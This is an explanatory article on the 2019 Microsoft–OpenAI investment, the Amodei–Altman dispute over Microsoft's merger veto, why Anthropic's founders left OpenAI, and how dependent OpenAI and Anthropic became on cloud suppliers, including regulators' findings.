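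The stories can be reconciled. Altman may have agreed to the demand early in the talks, then either failed to win it from Microsoft or never asked. Amodei found the provision in June and confronted Altman, who first denied it was there and then said Microsoft had refused to do without it. Amodei didn't believe him. This order of events fits everything in the table, including Altman's statement years later that he had forgotten the quarrel.

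They are much harder to reconcile if Altman told Amodei about Microsoft's refusal before June. Amodei would have known that he had lost the argument, and a merger veto in the contract should not have shocked him. He might still have been angry, because refusing to promise never to block a merger is different from adding a clause that creates the power to block one. But Altman would have had little reason to deny a provision he had already partly explained.

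The denial could also have been an honest mistake. A reader would have to combine the contract's voting rule with Microsoft's 85% share to see that Microsoft could block a merger by itself. Altman could have told Amodei that Microsoft had no merger veto because he remembered a vote of all the limited partners and had not considered Microsoft's share of it. Amodei would have seen a veto at once when he read the same terms.

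This explanation would be embarrassing for Altman, though still better than lying, because he was negotiating the most important contract in OpenAI's history and knew which term Amodei cared about most. It is less plausible if the draft Amodei read named Microsoft directly, as Farrow and Marantz's description suggests.

Altman's reported excuse, that Microsoft would not agree, is plausible because investors who put in most of a company's money usually insist on approving mergers, which can wipe out their stake. Amodei's suspicion is also plausible, because OpenAI badly needed the money and Altman could have decided not to risk annoying Microsoft by asking.

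### Weighing the witnesses

The best source is the internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which shows that the approval rights covered mergers, so Amodei was right that the provision existed. The memo does not record what Altman promised Amodei or how Altman reacted when Amodei complained.

The memo makes a flat denial by Altman harder to understand, because someone at OpenAI was writing down the approval rights in the same month that he supposedly said they did not exist. Altman may not have read the memo, or someone may have written it after the confrontation to clear up whether the rights existed.

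The evidence about the conversations themselves comes mainly from Amodei's side. Farrow and Marantz had more than 100 interviews, unpublished memos by Sutskever, and private notes that Amodei kept for years, according to the Generative AI Newsletter's *the new yorker just dropped a bomb on sam altman*. According to 龙's summary of Roose's account, in the years after the countries plan Amodei began recording moments when he thought Altman had misled him. So he may have written about the merger provision within days of finding it.

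Notes made at the time are much better evidence than memories from seven years later. But Amodei was keeping a record of being misled, so he would naturally have written down the broken promises and left out the meetings where Altman kept his word. This selection weakens the claim that Altman was habitually dishonest more than it weakens any single entry. If Amodei noted in June 2019 that he had read a clause aloud to Altman, he probably did, though he could still have misunderstood what Altman was denying.

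Amodei has much more at stake in the story now than he did then. He runs OpenAI's chief competitor, and he has called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack, according to 龙. By March 2026 the two companies were also in a dispute over the Pentagon, as Goldman describes in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026). A story in which he defended the charter and Altman deceived him helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. He also has a personal reason to believe it, since it justifies his decision to leave.

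Altman has as much to lose. If he denied a contract term to a senior colleague who was holding the text, people will reasonably doubt his other assurances about safety. Saying that he does not remember is convenient because no document can prove him wrong, but it may also be true. He was closing a billion-dollar deal while running a company, and people forget arguments that the other person remembers. Still, it is unusual to have a contract read aloud to you, and saying he does not remember it is weaker than denying that it happened.

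The journalists also chose their material. Farrow and Marantz titled their 16,000-word article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). An episode about a denied contract term was exactly what they were looking for. It could still be true, and they asked Altman for his side.

Besides his interviews, Roose obtained internal emails and chat logs. The summaries of his work are less reliable. 量子位 places the quarrel over the Microsoft contract after one about GPT-3's test customers, but OpenAI did not begin that test until 2020, a year after the deal. Since 量子位 gets this order wrong, it may also have simplified what Altman told Amodei. 龙's report that Altman blamed Microsoft also deserves some caution, because the other summary leaves it out.

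Hao writes that Altman told people what they wanted to hear and that they found out too late, which closely matches the New Yorker story. Her book came out in 2025, a year before either article. Her account, Farrow and Marantz's, and Roose's shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations, because they were all reporting on a small group of former colleagues and probably spoke to many of the same people. According to 龙, the two sides agreed not to disparage each other in public when the founders left, which may help explain why so much of the story reached the public through private notes and unnamed sources.

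The veto almost certainly existed, and Amodei very probably objected to it in 2019. Altman probably gave him some assurance first, since both the New Yorker account and one of the two summaries of Roose mention it. The denial and the reading aloud probably happened roughly as Amodei describes, but the evidence does not show whether Altman was lying, careless or confused.

The claim that Altman never raised the demand with Microsoft is the least certain, because Amodei was inferring what happened in talks between other people. The negotiating drafts could settle it. If OpenAI's lawyers proposed an exception for charter mergers and Microsoft's lawyers removed it, Altman told Amodei the truth about Microsoft. If no draft contained such an exception, Amodei's suspicion was probably right.

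## Did the deal cause the departures?

Press accounts of the split tend to merge four explanations. Anthropic's founders may have opposed taking Microsoft's money, opposed particular terms of the contract, opposed selling AI products at all, or stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders. All four could be partly true, but they imply different remedies. If the founders objected to the money, OpenAI could have kept them only by ending the partnership. If they objected to the terms, OpenAI needed a new contract, and if they objected to selling products, it needed to close the API. If they no longer trusted Altman and Brockman, none of those changes would have been enough.

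### The early coverage

The Financial Times linked the split to Microsoft within six months of the resignations. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, May 28, 2021) reported that Anthropic had raised $124 million. Citing two people familiar with the split, it said the split "followed differences over the group's direction" after OpenAI took Microsoft's "landmark $1bn investment". Matuschak's page of public notes, *Anthropic AI*, lists the sentence under the question of why Anthropic was founded.

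The sentence gives only the order of events: the investment came first, then the differences, then the split. Readers cannot tell from it whether the people who left had opposed the investment, and the differences over "direction" could have concerned products, publishing or management. It is still useful evidence because the reporters found two sources soon after the split, before the companies had rival chatbots to sell.

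AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* went further, calling OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal" and pointing to the billion dollars, the Azure supercomputer and the exclusive license. That was the publication's own judgment, and it is little evidence of what the eleven people who left were thinking. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, says that Jack Clark feared "industrial capture", as did Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models and who also left for Anthropic. But it explains the phrase as OpenAI monopolizing AI, which is a worry more about OpenAI's power than Microsoft's.

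### Amodei's denial

In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei why he had left OpenAI. "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False," Amodei answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He acknowledged that there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft". He also denied the other common explanation, that they left because they didn't like commercialization. His team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI commercialized, and he said, "I was involved in commercialization."

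He instead attributed his departure to a disagreement over how to bring powerful AI into the world. He wanted an approach that was "cautious, straightforward, honest" and built trust, with safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought it was unproductive to argue with a boss whose vision differed from his own, and better to leave with people he trusted and try his own approach. If it worked, he thought other companies would copy it.

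Amodei denies only that dislike of the deal was the reason for leaving. He concedes that people argued over its terms, which is consistent with his fight over Microsoft's power to block mergers.

He also had reasons to play down Microsoft's part. Anthropic had by then raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon (Fortune, 2023), so it would have been awkward to say he had quit OpenAI over a $1 billion investment from another technology giant. If the founders' non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI still applied in 2024, it would have let him talk about competing visions but not call Altman a liar. He came close when he said of arguing with someone else's vision, "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?"

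By June 2026 he was blunter. Business Today (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

### Microsoft's money and Microsoft's terms

No evidence has come out that any of Anthropic's founders argued in 2019 that OpenAI should refuse Microsoft's money, or declined to use the computers it paid for. One would expect some if they had opposed the money itself. They trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machine, and when they planned Anthropic, they assumed that somebody would provide billions.

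One report does suggest resistance to the deal. According to The Information, in a profile that Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated into Chinese, Amodei's safety team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach the level of AGI, and their fears delayed Microsoft's investment by months. The team could have had these fears without objecting to Microsoft as an investor. Whether the model would reach AGI also mattered commercially, because OpenAI meant to license only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. If the report is right, Amodei's team had enough influence to delay a billion-dollar investment, but there is no sign that they tried to stop it altogether.

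The evidence that he objected to particular terms is much better, because of the merger dispute. But if that dispute alone explained his departure, we would expect him to have raised it again when he negotiated over staying in late 2020, and none of his reported conditions then concerned the Microsoft contract. Perhaps he had given up on the point because Microsoft was unlikely to surrender a right it already held. Or the clause may have mattered less to him by then than what he thought it had shown about Altman.

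### Selling products

Amodei helped with the API, and Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start, as AI Business noted. People who opposed selling AI would probably have done neither. In its May 2021 funding announcement, which Matuschak quotes, Anthropic said it wanted to build more capable and reliable systems and "then deploy these systems". The announcement is the closest thing to a joint statement of purpose from the founders at the time, and people opposed to releasing AI would not describe their plans that way.

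龙, summarizing Roose, reports that Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI and thought it betrayed the founding promise to work without needing to make financial returns. That seems to contradict what Amodei told Fridman.

A memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI partly resolves this. Hagey and Jin report in To Vima that he divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on AGI's wider dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

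A quarter is a substantial share, whatever he was measuring. He apparently accepted selling as a way to support other work but objected to a company organized mainly around it. So he could have disliked how commercial OpenAI was becoming and still truthfully told Fridman that he had not left over commercialization.

Anthropic's next steps are consistent with this. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but did not release it, and later said it had used the time for safety research. It launched Claude a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, according to a Reuters article in Daily Sabah. The founders did sell their technology, but at least at first they were slower to do so than OpenAI.

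### Promises, credit and the language project

If distrust caused the departures, we should find complaints from the time that were about people more than policies, and final demands aimed at those same people. There are many of both, and some of the complaints predate the Microsoft deal.

In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's important contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, including one future Anthropic co-founder. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be.

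Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Farrow and Marantz, whom thezvi quotes, report that all three men confirmed the arrangement. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic" on Altman's part, and said that he and Sutskever had objected to it. Altman disputed the magazine's account of it as a secret deal for the top job. The two promises do not flatly contradict each other, since Brockman and Sutskever could have the power to remove the chief executive without running the company. But Altman had given power over his own position to the two people Amodei had asked to be protected from, and had not told Amodei.

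The next fight was over the language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused to let him. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down as its head if Brockman joined. At a staff meeting, Dario gave a list of reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that senior executives were using his preferences in their own dispute. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

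There was also resentment over credit. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide without at first saying who the slides were for. Amodei was angry when he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama without him. His promotion in November 2019 came with a promise of the same publicity that Brockman and Sutskever got.

It is hard to connect any of this to Microsoft. It also complicates Anthropic's preferred story that its founders left over safety. An executive who wants an equal share of publicity may be sincere about safety, but he also has ordinary ambitions. Amodei also won the argument about Brockman, so OpenAI's leaders were not simply overruling him in these years.

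### The accusation of plotting

The truce that followed the promotion lasted a few months. Altman then called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive. Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

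Farrow and Marantz tell much the same story, partly from Dario's notes, but in their version Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting a coup. Altman told them he didn't remember it quite that way and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". His version fits Hagey and Jin's account fairly well, since collecting complaints for the board would be office politics, and arguably a legitimate use of the board, which supervises the chief executive. But it does not explain why, in both accounts, the executive he named as his source denied telling him anything.

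By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He had shown the review to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw it. Dario concluded in his notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Farrow and Marantz do not say when he wrote this.

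### Two customer lists

The later quarrels were more directly about safety. During GPT-3's private test, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. According to 量子位, he suspected OpenAI's leaders of bypassing its review process to sell faster.

If he was right, this was serious, because unvetted customers would undermine OpenAI's safety argument for the API. But the discrepancy could also be innocent. OpenAI was adding customers throughout the test, so an accurate list might have been out of date within weeks, and the sales and safety staff may have kept separate lists. The dates of the two lists and the names of whoever approved the extra customers would probably show whether it was innocent, but neither Chinese summary of Roose's article includes these details or Altman's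 explanation.

In the same year, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested letting him test GPT-3. Clark blocked the invitation because West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Roose presents the episode as another example of Altman's recklessness. The episode also shows that Clark, as policy director, could still block a customer in 2020, at least when he knew about the proposal.

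### How colleagues saw the safety group

Other people at OpenAI found Amodei and his allies hard to work with. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would announce that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right. Invoking safety became a way to win any argument, because anyone who disagreed with him seemed to be admitting that they did not care about safety. This infuriated people on other teams.

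While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research openly, Amodei pushed for reviews of "information hazards" and made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private, Z Finance reports. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. These were sensible precautions for someone who thought AI research could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but colleagues outside the group must have felt that a faction was keeping the lab's most important work to itself. According to 量子位, OpenAI's leaders came to suspect that Amodei was using safety to take control of decisions.

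The colleagues' complaints help explain how reasonable people at OpenAI could have seen the same events as a power struggle, but they do not show that Amodei was wrong about Altman. Hao gives more weight to belief, writing in *Gods and Demons* that the founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. If Amodei thought the stakes were that high, a misleading answer about a customer list would have alarmed him more than it would most executives.

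### The last demands and the resignations

Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. According to Roose, he also required that the safety team have a veto over new product releases. OpenAI refused.

A safety team that cannot stop a release can only advise, and Amodei believed that OpenAI's leaders would ignore advice whenever it cost them money. But OpenAI had understandable reasons to refuse. According to 量子位, the veto would have belonged to a team that Amodei led, and he also wanted to stop reporting to Altman. Together, the two demands would have let him block Altman's products without Altman being able to overrule him. OpenAI could have offered to give the veto to the board or an independent committee, but neither summary mentions such a compromise.

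According to 龙, Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped the demand would force him to make concessions, so it is doubtful that the veto alone would have kept Amodei. The seven founders were already using a private Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". By then, Altman was right to suspect that the Amodeis were organizing behind his back, whether or not he had been earlier in the year.

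Still, the demands are among the best evidence about motive, because Amodei made them when he stood to gain by asking for what he wanted. They concerned who would supervise him, whom he would have to work with, and who could veto a release. The veto relates indirectly to the Microsoft deal, since it might have let him hold back a model that Microsoft was waiting for. But as far as is known, he did not ask OpenAI to renegotiate the contract or stop selling GPT-3.

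Both sides then hired lawyers to arrange what they called "The Divorce", and Daniela led the negotiations for the founders. The founders could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, then could not solicit any more for a year. They could also take some internal research documents.

At a video staff meeting in December 2020, Altman reported on research progress, then handed over to Amodei, who announced that he and six others were leaving to start an AI organization focused on safety. Employees filled the chat with exclamation marks and wondered who would train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all". Moments later, OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack, and remotely locked their laptops. Daily Sabah reports that many employees took the departures as a rebuke of Altman's approach.

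### Seventeen months

The founders stayed a long time after the events that supposedly drove them out.

| Event | Approximate months before the resignations |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei objects to the countries plan | 36 |
| He finds the merger provision | 18 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI announce the investment | 17 |
| Altman tells the board of Amodei's promotion | 13 |
| The executives review one another | 9 |
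| OpenAI launches the API | 6 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI announce the GPT-3 license | 3 |

The timing rules out the simplest version of the story, in which OpenAI took Microsoft's money and the founders left in response. People who rejected the money on principle would not have spent most of those 17 months building a model on Microsoft's hardware and helping to sell it. The GPT-3 license could not have started the split either, because Kaplan had suggested starting a company in 2019, months before Microsoft announced the license. The license might have prompted the final decision to leave, but none of the accounts of the last weeks mentions it.

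Amodei's promotion is evidence against the view that the merger dispute settled his decision to leave. Five months after he reportedly read the clause aloud to Altman, he asked for a job reporting directly to Altman. A year later he refused to report to Altman at all. An executive might seek a promotion under a boss he distrusts to keep a closer eye on him, but the simpler reading is that Amodei thought the relationship could still work in late 2019 and changed his mind during 2020.

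The deal could still have caused the departures despite the delay. Even if Amodei was unhappy, he had good reasons to wait. In 2019 he could not have trained GPT-3 at a start-up with no computers, and investors would have had less reason to give him $124 million before his team had built it. He also needed time to gather co-founders. The deal's effects came slowly too, starting with the supercomputer, followed by GPT-3 and then the customers whose names were on the disputed lists.

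The Financial Times could be right that the differences followed Microsoft's investment, and Amodei could also be right that he did not leave because of it. The investment could have led to a conflict that, along with others, contributed to his departure, even if the investment itself was not his reason for leaving.

Distrust of Altman and Brockman is the best-supported explanation for Amodei's own departure. The Microsoft deal probably added to that distrust by leading to what he saw as a broken promise and by speeding up the move into products. There is too little evidence to say much about why the others left. Clark had quarreled with colleagues over GPT-3, Daniela had quarreled with Brockman, and more junior researchers may simply have wanted to keep working with the people who had built GPT-3.

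Refusing Microsoft might not have kept Amodei at OpenAI. His conflict with Brockman was well under way before the deal, and Amazon or Google would probably also have wanted the right to approve mergers.

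## Compute dependence

Compute dependence is a lab's need for computing power that it cannot readily get elsewhere, which gives the supplier influence over it.

The idea comes from resource dependence theory. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. The pressure is greatest when the resource is important, the supplier can choose who gets it, and there are few other sources. An AI lab can't work without electricity, for example, but a utility usually has to serve every customer on published terms, so it has little influence over the lab's research. A cloud company, by contrast, can choose its customers and offer each one a different price.

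Compute dependence is different from ownership and from legal control, which is the right to make a company's decisions, for instance by appointing most of its directors. Reid Hoffman's foundation owned part of OpenAI LP but supplied no computers, while a cloud company that owns no shares in a lab could still halt the lab's next training run. A lab that rents computers isn't necessarily dependent on the supplier. If it rents 100 GPUs this month and could rent similar ones from another company next month, it is an ordinary customer.

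Five questions help to judge how dependent a lab is:

1. What share of its compute comes from one supplier?
2. How much time and money would it take to switch?
3. Does a contract stop it from switching?
4. Does the supplier have a say in its decisions?
5. Does the supplier also compete with it?

Evidence that Microsoft's role as a supplier gave it the power to pressure OpenAI is not evidence that it used that power.

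### Discounts from three clouds, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI changed suppliers easily at first. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, which GeekWire found in the court files, shows that Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. The contract was due for renewal that September. In late August, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return.

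Altman had a competing offer before the old contract ran out. No known contract stopped OpenAI from switching suppliers, and no supplier had a say in its decisions. Google competed directly with OpenAI through DeepMind but took on the Dota 2 project when Microsoft refused.

OpenAI did depend on discounts. Microsoft's donation was worth about $17 million a year, roughly twice what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in the 2017 tax year, and a supplier can decline to renew a gift without breaking any promise. In return, Microsoft wanted publicity, including what the slide deck called a "halo effect" for its new GPU service. This was easy for OpenAI to provide because it had little effect on the research. But publicity was not worth enough to Microsoft to justify paying for 10,000 servers, so OpenAI had to offer something more valuable to get that much computing.

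### One supplier, 2019 and 2020

By the end of July 2019, OpenAI looked dependent on Microsoft by almost every measure. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and could block a merger. Even if the contract had allowed OpenAI to switch providers, the move would have been slow. Microsoft announced OpenAI's supercomputer ten months after the deal, so another cloud company might have needed most of a year to build a comparable machine. Competition from Microsoft was the least serious problem, since its own language models were well behind OpenAI's.

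The exclusivity probably made it harder to raise money too. Amazon and Google had little reason to invest in a company that would have to spend their money on Azure. OpenAI could still approach investors who didn't own clouds, but few of them could provide billions of dollars. So agreeing to buy computing only from Microsoft also made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft for investment.

### The revenue target, 2021 to 2023

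OpenAI soon needed more money. While negotiating the next investment in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". His readiness to make concessions suggests that he did not think he had a good alternative. The companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion that March.

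The clearest evidence that Microsoft's wishes affected OpenAI's priorities comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships in 2022. She wrote in notes at the time that people at the company cited $100 million in revenue more than any other goal that year. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach this figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had told her the target mattered for Microsoft's continued investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies.

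Murati's notes are good evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed, since she wrote them before anyone was suing over the matter. They are weaker evidence about Microsoft, because her information came from Altman, who might have wanted the revenue anyway and found it easier to say that Microsoft insisted on it. But his explanation is plausible, because an investor considering $10 billion would want to see that somebody would pay for the product, and $100 million is only 1% of that sum.

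Any large investor might have set such a target, but OpenAI's position was unusual because it would have needed Microsoft's consent to use another cloud if it missed. A start-up with several possible suppliers could have switched to one that cared less about revenue.

Microsoft made the $10 billion investment in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. That month, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked whether he preferred a particular date, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched a $20-a-month subscription on February 1.

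Altman had already planned the subscription, so Nadella does not seem to have forced it on OpenAI. Altman said the only real reason to hurry was that OpenAI was out of capacity. It had six million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. But Altman did consult his supplier about when to launch the product, which shows how close the relationship had become.

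### Microsoft and the November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 without asking Microsoft, which shows that Microsoft did not have legal control. Microsoft still had leverage because it could hire OpenAI's staff. Within about a day, its lawyers had prepared a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion.

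Few other companies could have made that offer, because researchers who build large models need enormous computers as well as salaries, and Microsoft already ran the machines they used. The staff had other reasons to support Altman, including personal loyalty and their stakes in the company. But the offer made their threat to leave much more believable, because they could have continued similar work at Microsoft.

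Altman then consulted Microsoft about who should sit on the new board. When he suggested one person, whose name the court has redacted, Nadella replied "No". Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected to the economist Larry Summers as "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider was helping to choose the people who would supervise the nonprofit's mission. GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a shadow veto, though "veto" is perhaps too strong given Summers's appointment.

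### Getting out of exclusivity, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could buy computing from other cloud providers before it could sell through them. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy capacity from Oracle, for example, but it had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it first.

Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when the companies renegotiated their partnership. In return, according to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion.

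OpenAI negotiated under pressure because it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on finishing by the end of the year. According to Nolan's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025), the talks took nearly a year. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had given up exclusivity it "was struggling to meet anyway". If he is right, Microsoft got a very large order in return for a right that had become hard to use.

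Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services. But under the October agreement, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies still had to run on Azure. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would sell its technology to businesses through Amazon, and Microsoft disputed OpenAI's right to do so. The Information reported that Nadella and Altman met several times to avoid a legal fight.

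In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, though they must normally appear on Azure first. Through 2030, OpenAI must also keep paying Microsoft a share of the revenue that the agreement covers, up to an undisclosed total. The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft may therefore still earn money when OpenAI sells to a customer on Amazon's cloud.

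By November 2026 OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Oracle had about 41% of this and Azure about 34%. Amazon's share was probably about 19%, judging by its total for OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI now has several large suppliers, but these figures do not show which one provides most of its computing today, because the contracts cover different periods and some of the values are upper limits.

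| Test | 2016–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share from one supplier | One main supplier at a time | All cloud computing | All cloud computing | Largest has about 41% of signed contracts |
| Cost of switching | Low | Most of a year to replace the supercomputer | High, with ChatGPT short of capacity | High, but OpenAI could move some of the work |
| Contractual bar | None known | Exclusivity | Exclusivity | No exclusivity, but very large purchase commitments |
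| Say in decisions | None known | Approval of Major Decisions | The same, plus informal advice on directors | Approval of the 2025 restructuring, then a 27% stake |
| Competition | Google | Microsoft, weakly | Microsoft sells the same models | Microsoft also builds its own |

### Microsoft needed OpenAI too

One counterargument is that the dependence was mutual, and two companies that need each other equally cannot easily pressure each other. Microsoft built Copilot and its Azure OpenAI Service on OpenAI's models, and Nadella testified that Microsoft was taking on a massive dependency. He said the worst outcome of the November 2023 crisis would have been OpenAI's staff leaving for a competitor.

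Microsoft also came to rely on OpenAI as a customer. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year ending June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at year-end. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

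This reply is strong for recent years but weak for 2019 and 2020. OpenAI had no other cloud provider then, while Microsoft earned little from OpenAI and had many other customers.

Even later, a break would have hurt OpenAI sooner than Microsoft. If Microsoft had cut off OpenAI's access to its computers in 2023, ChatGPT would have stopped the same day. If OpenAI had stopped supplying new models, Microsoft could presumably have kept selling the ones it already had, and would have been hurt only as those models became outdated. Courts would probably have stepped in before either company went that far, but the difference would still have affected how they bargained.

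Microsoft has since worked to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. By June 2026 it was building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). In October its AI chief told staff that one of these models outperformed OpenAI's flagship and had required a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). Microsoft also offers Anthropic's Claude in its office software.

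Mutual dependence would not have reassured Amodei much, because it gives both companies a reason to continue the partnership but not to slow down. A safety team that wanted to delay a profitable model would have had to persuade two companies that needed the revenue.

### What regulators found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year examining how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. British merger law has three levels:

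- Material influence means that a company can affect another's policy.
- De facto control means that it decides the policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes.
- A controlling interest usually means that it has more than half of the votes.

Under this law, a merger takes place when a company reaches the first level or moves up to a higher one. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had never moved up to de facto control. The CMA normally has only four months to act after a merger becomes public, so it was too late to review the 2019 change, and there was no later change to review.

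The decision was a legal victory for Microsoft, and many people saw it that way, but the CMA decided only that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The CMA also took account of recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute, so it might have had more trouble reaching the same conclusion a year earlier. Its finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Microsoft's Michael Wetter that the company had "no role".

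In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the AI labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The contracts also included revenue-sharing, consultation and exclusivity rights. The staff did not apply a legal test or accuse anyone of breaking the law.

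The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and more expensive for the partner labs to switch cloud providers. The cloud companies could also learn sensitive technical and business information that their competitors did not have. These concerns cover much of what makes a lab dependent, but the staff did not show that any of these harms had happened.

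Both regulators were interested in competition. Neither tried to work out whether Microsoft had affected OpenAI's decisions about safety.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's founders needed outside compute as much as OpenAI did, but they did not rely on a single company for long. Google invested in early 2023. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and became Anthropic's main cloud provider. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion and Nvidia one of up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure.

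In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It could not review Amazon's investment because Anthropic's British business was too small.

Much more became public on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. The amounts below come from that filing, its exhibits and a later amendment, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

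| Supplier | Computing Anthropic has agreed to buy | Money for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, and an option to buy $10 billion of shares |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | $18 billion invested |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion, under the November 2025 deal |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | None reported |
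| Broadcom | A lease of chips | Up to $42 billion in credit toward the rent |

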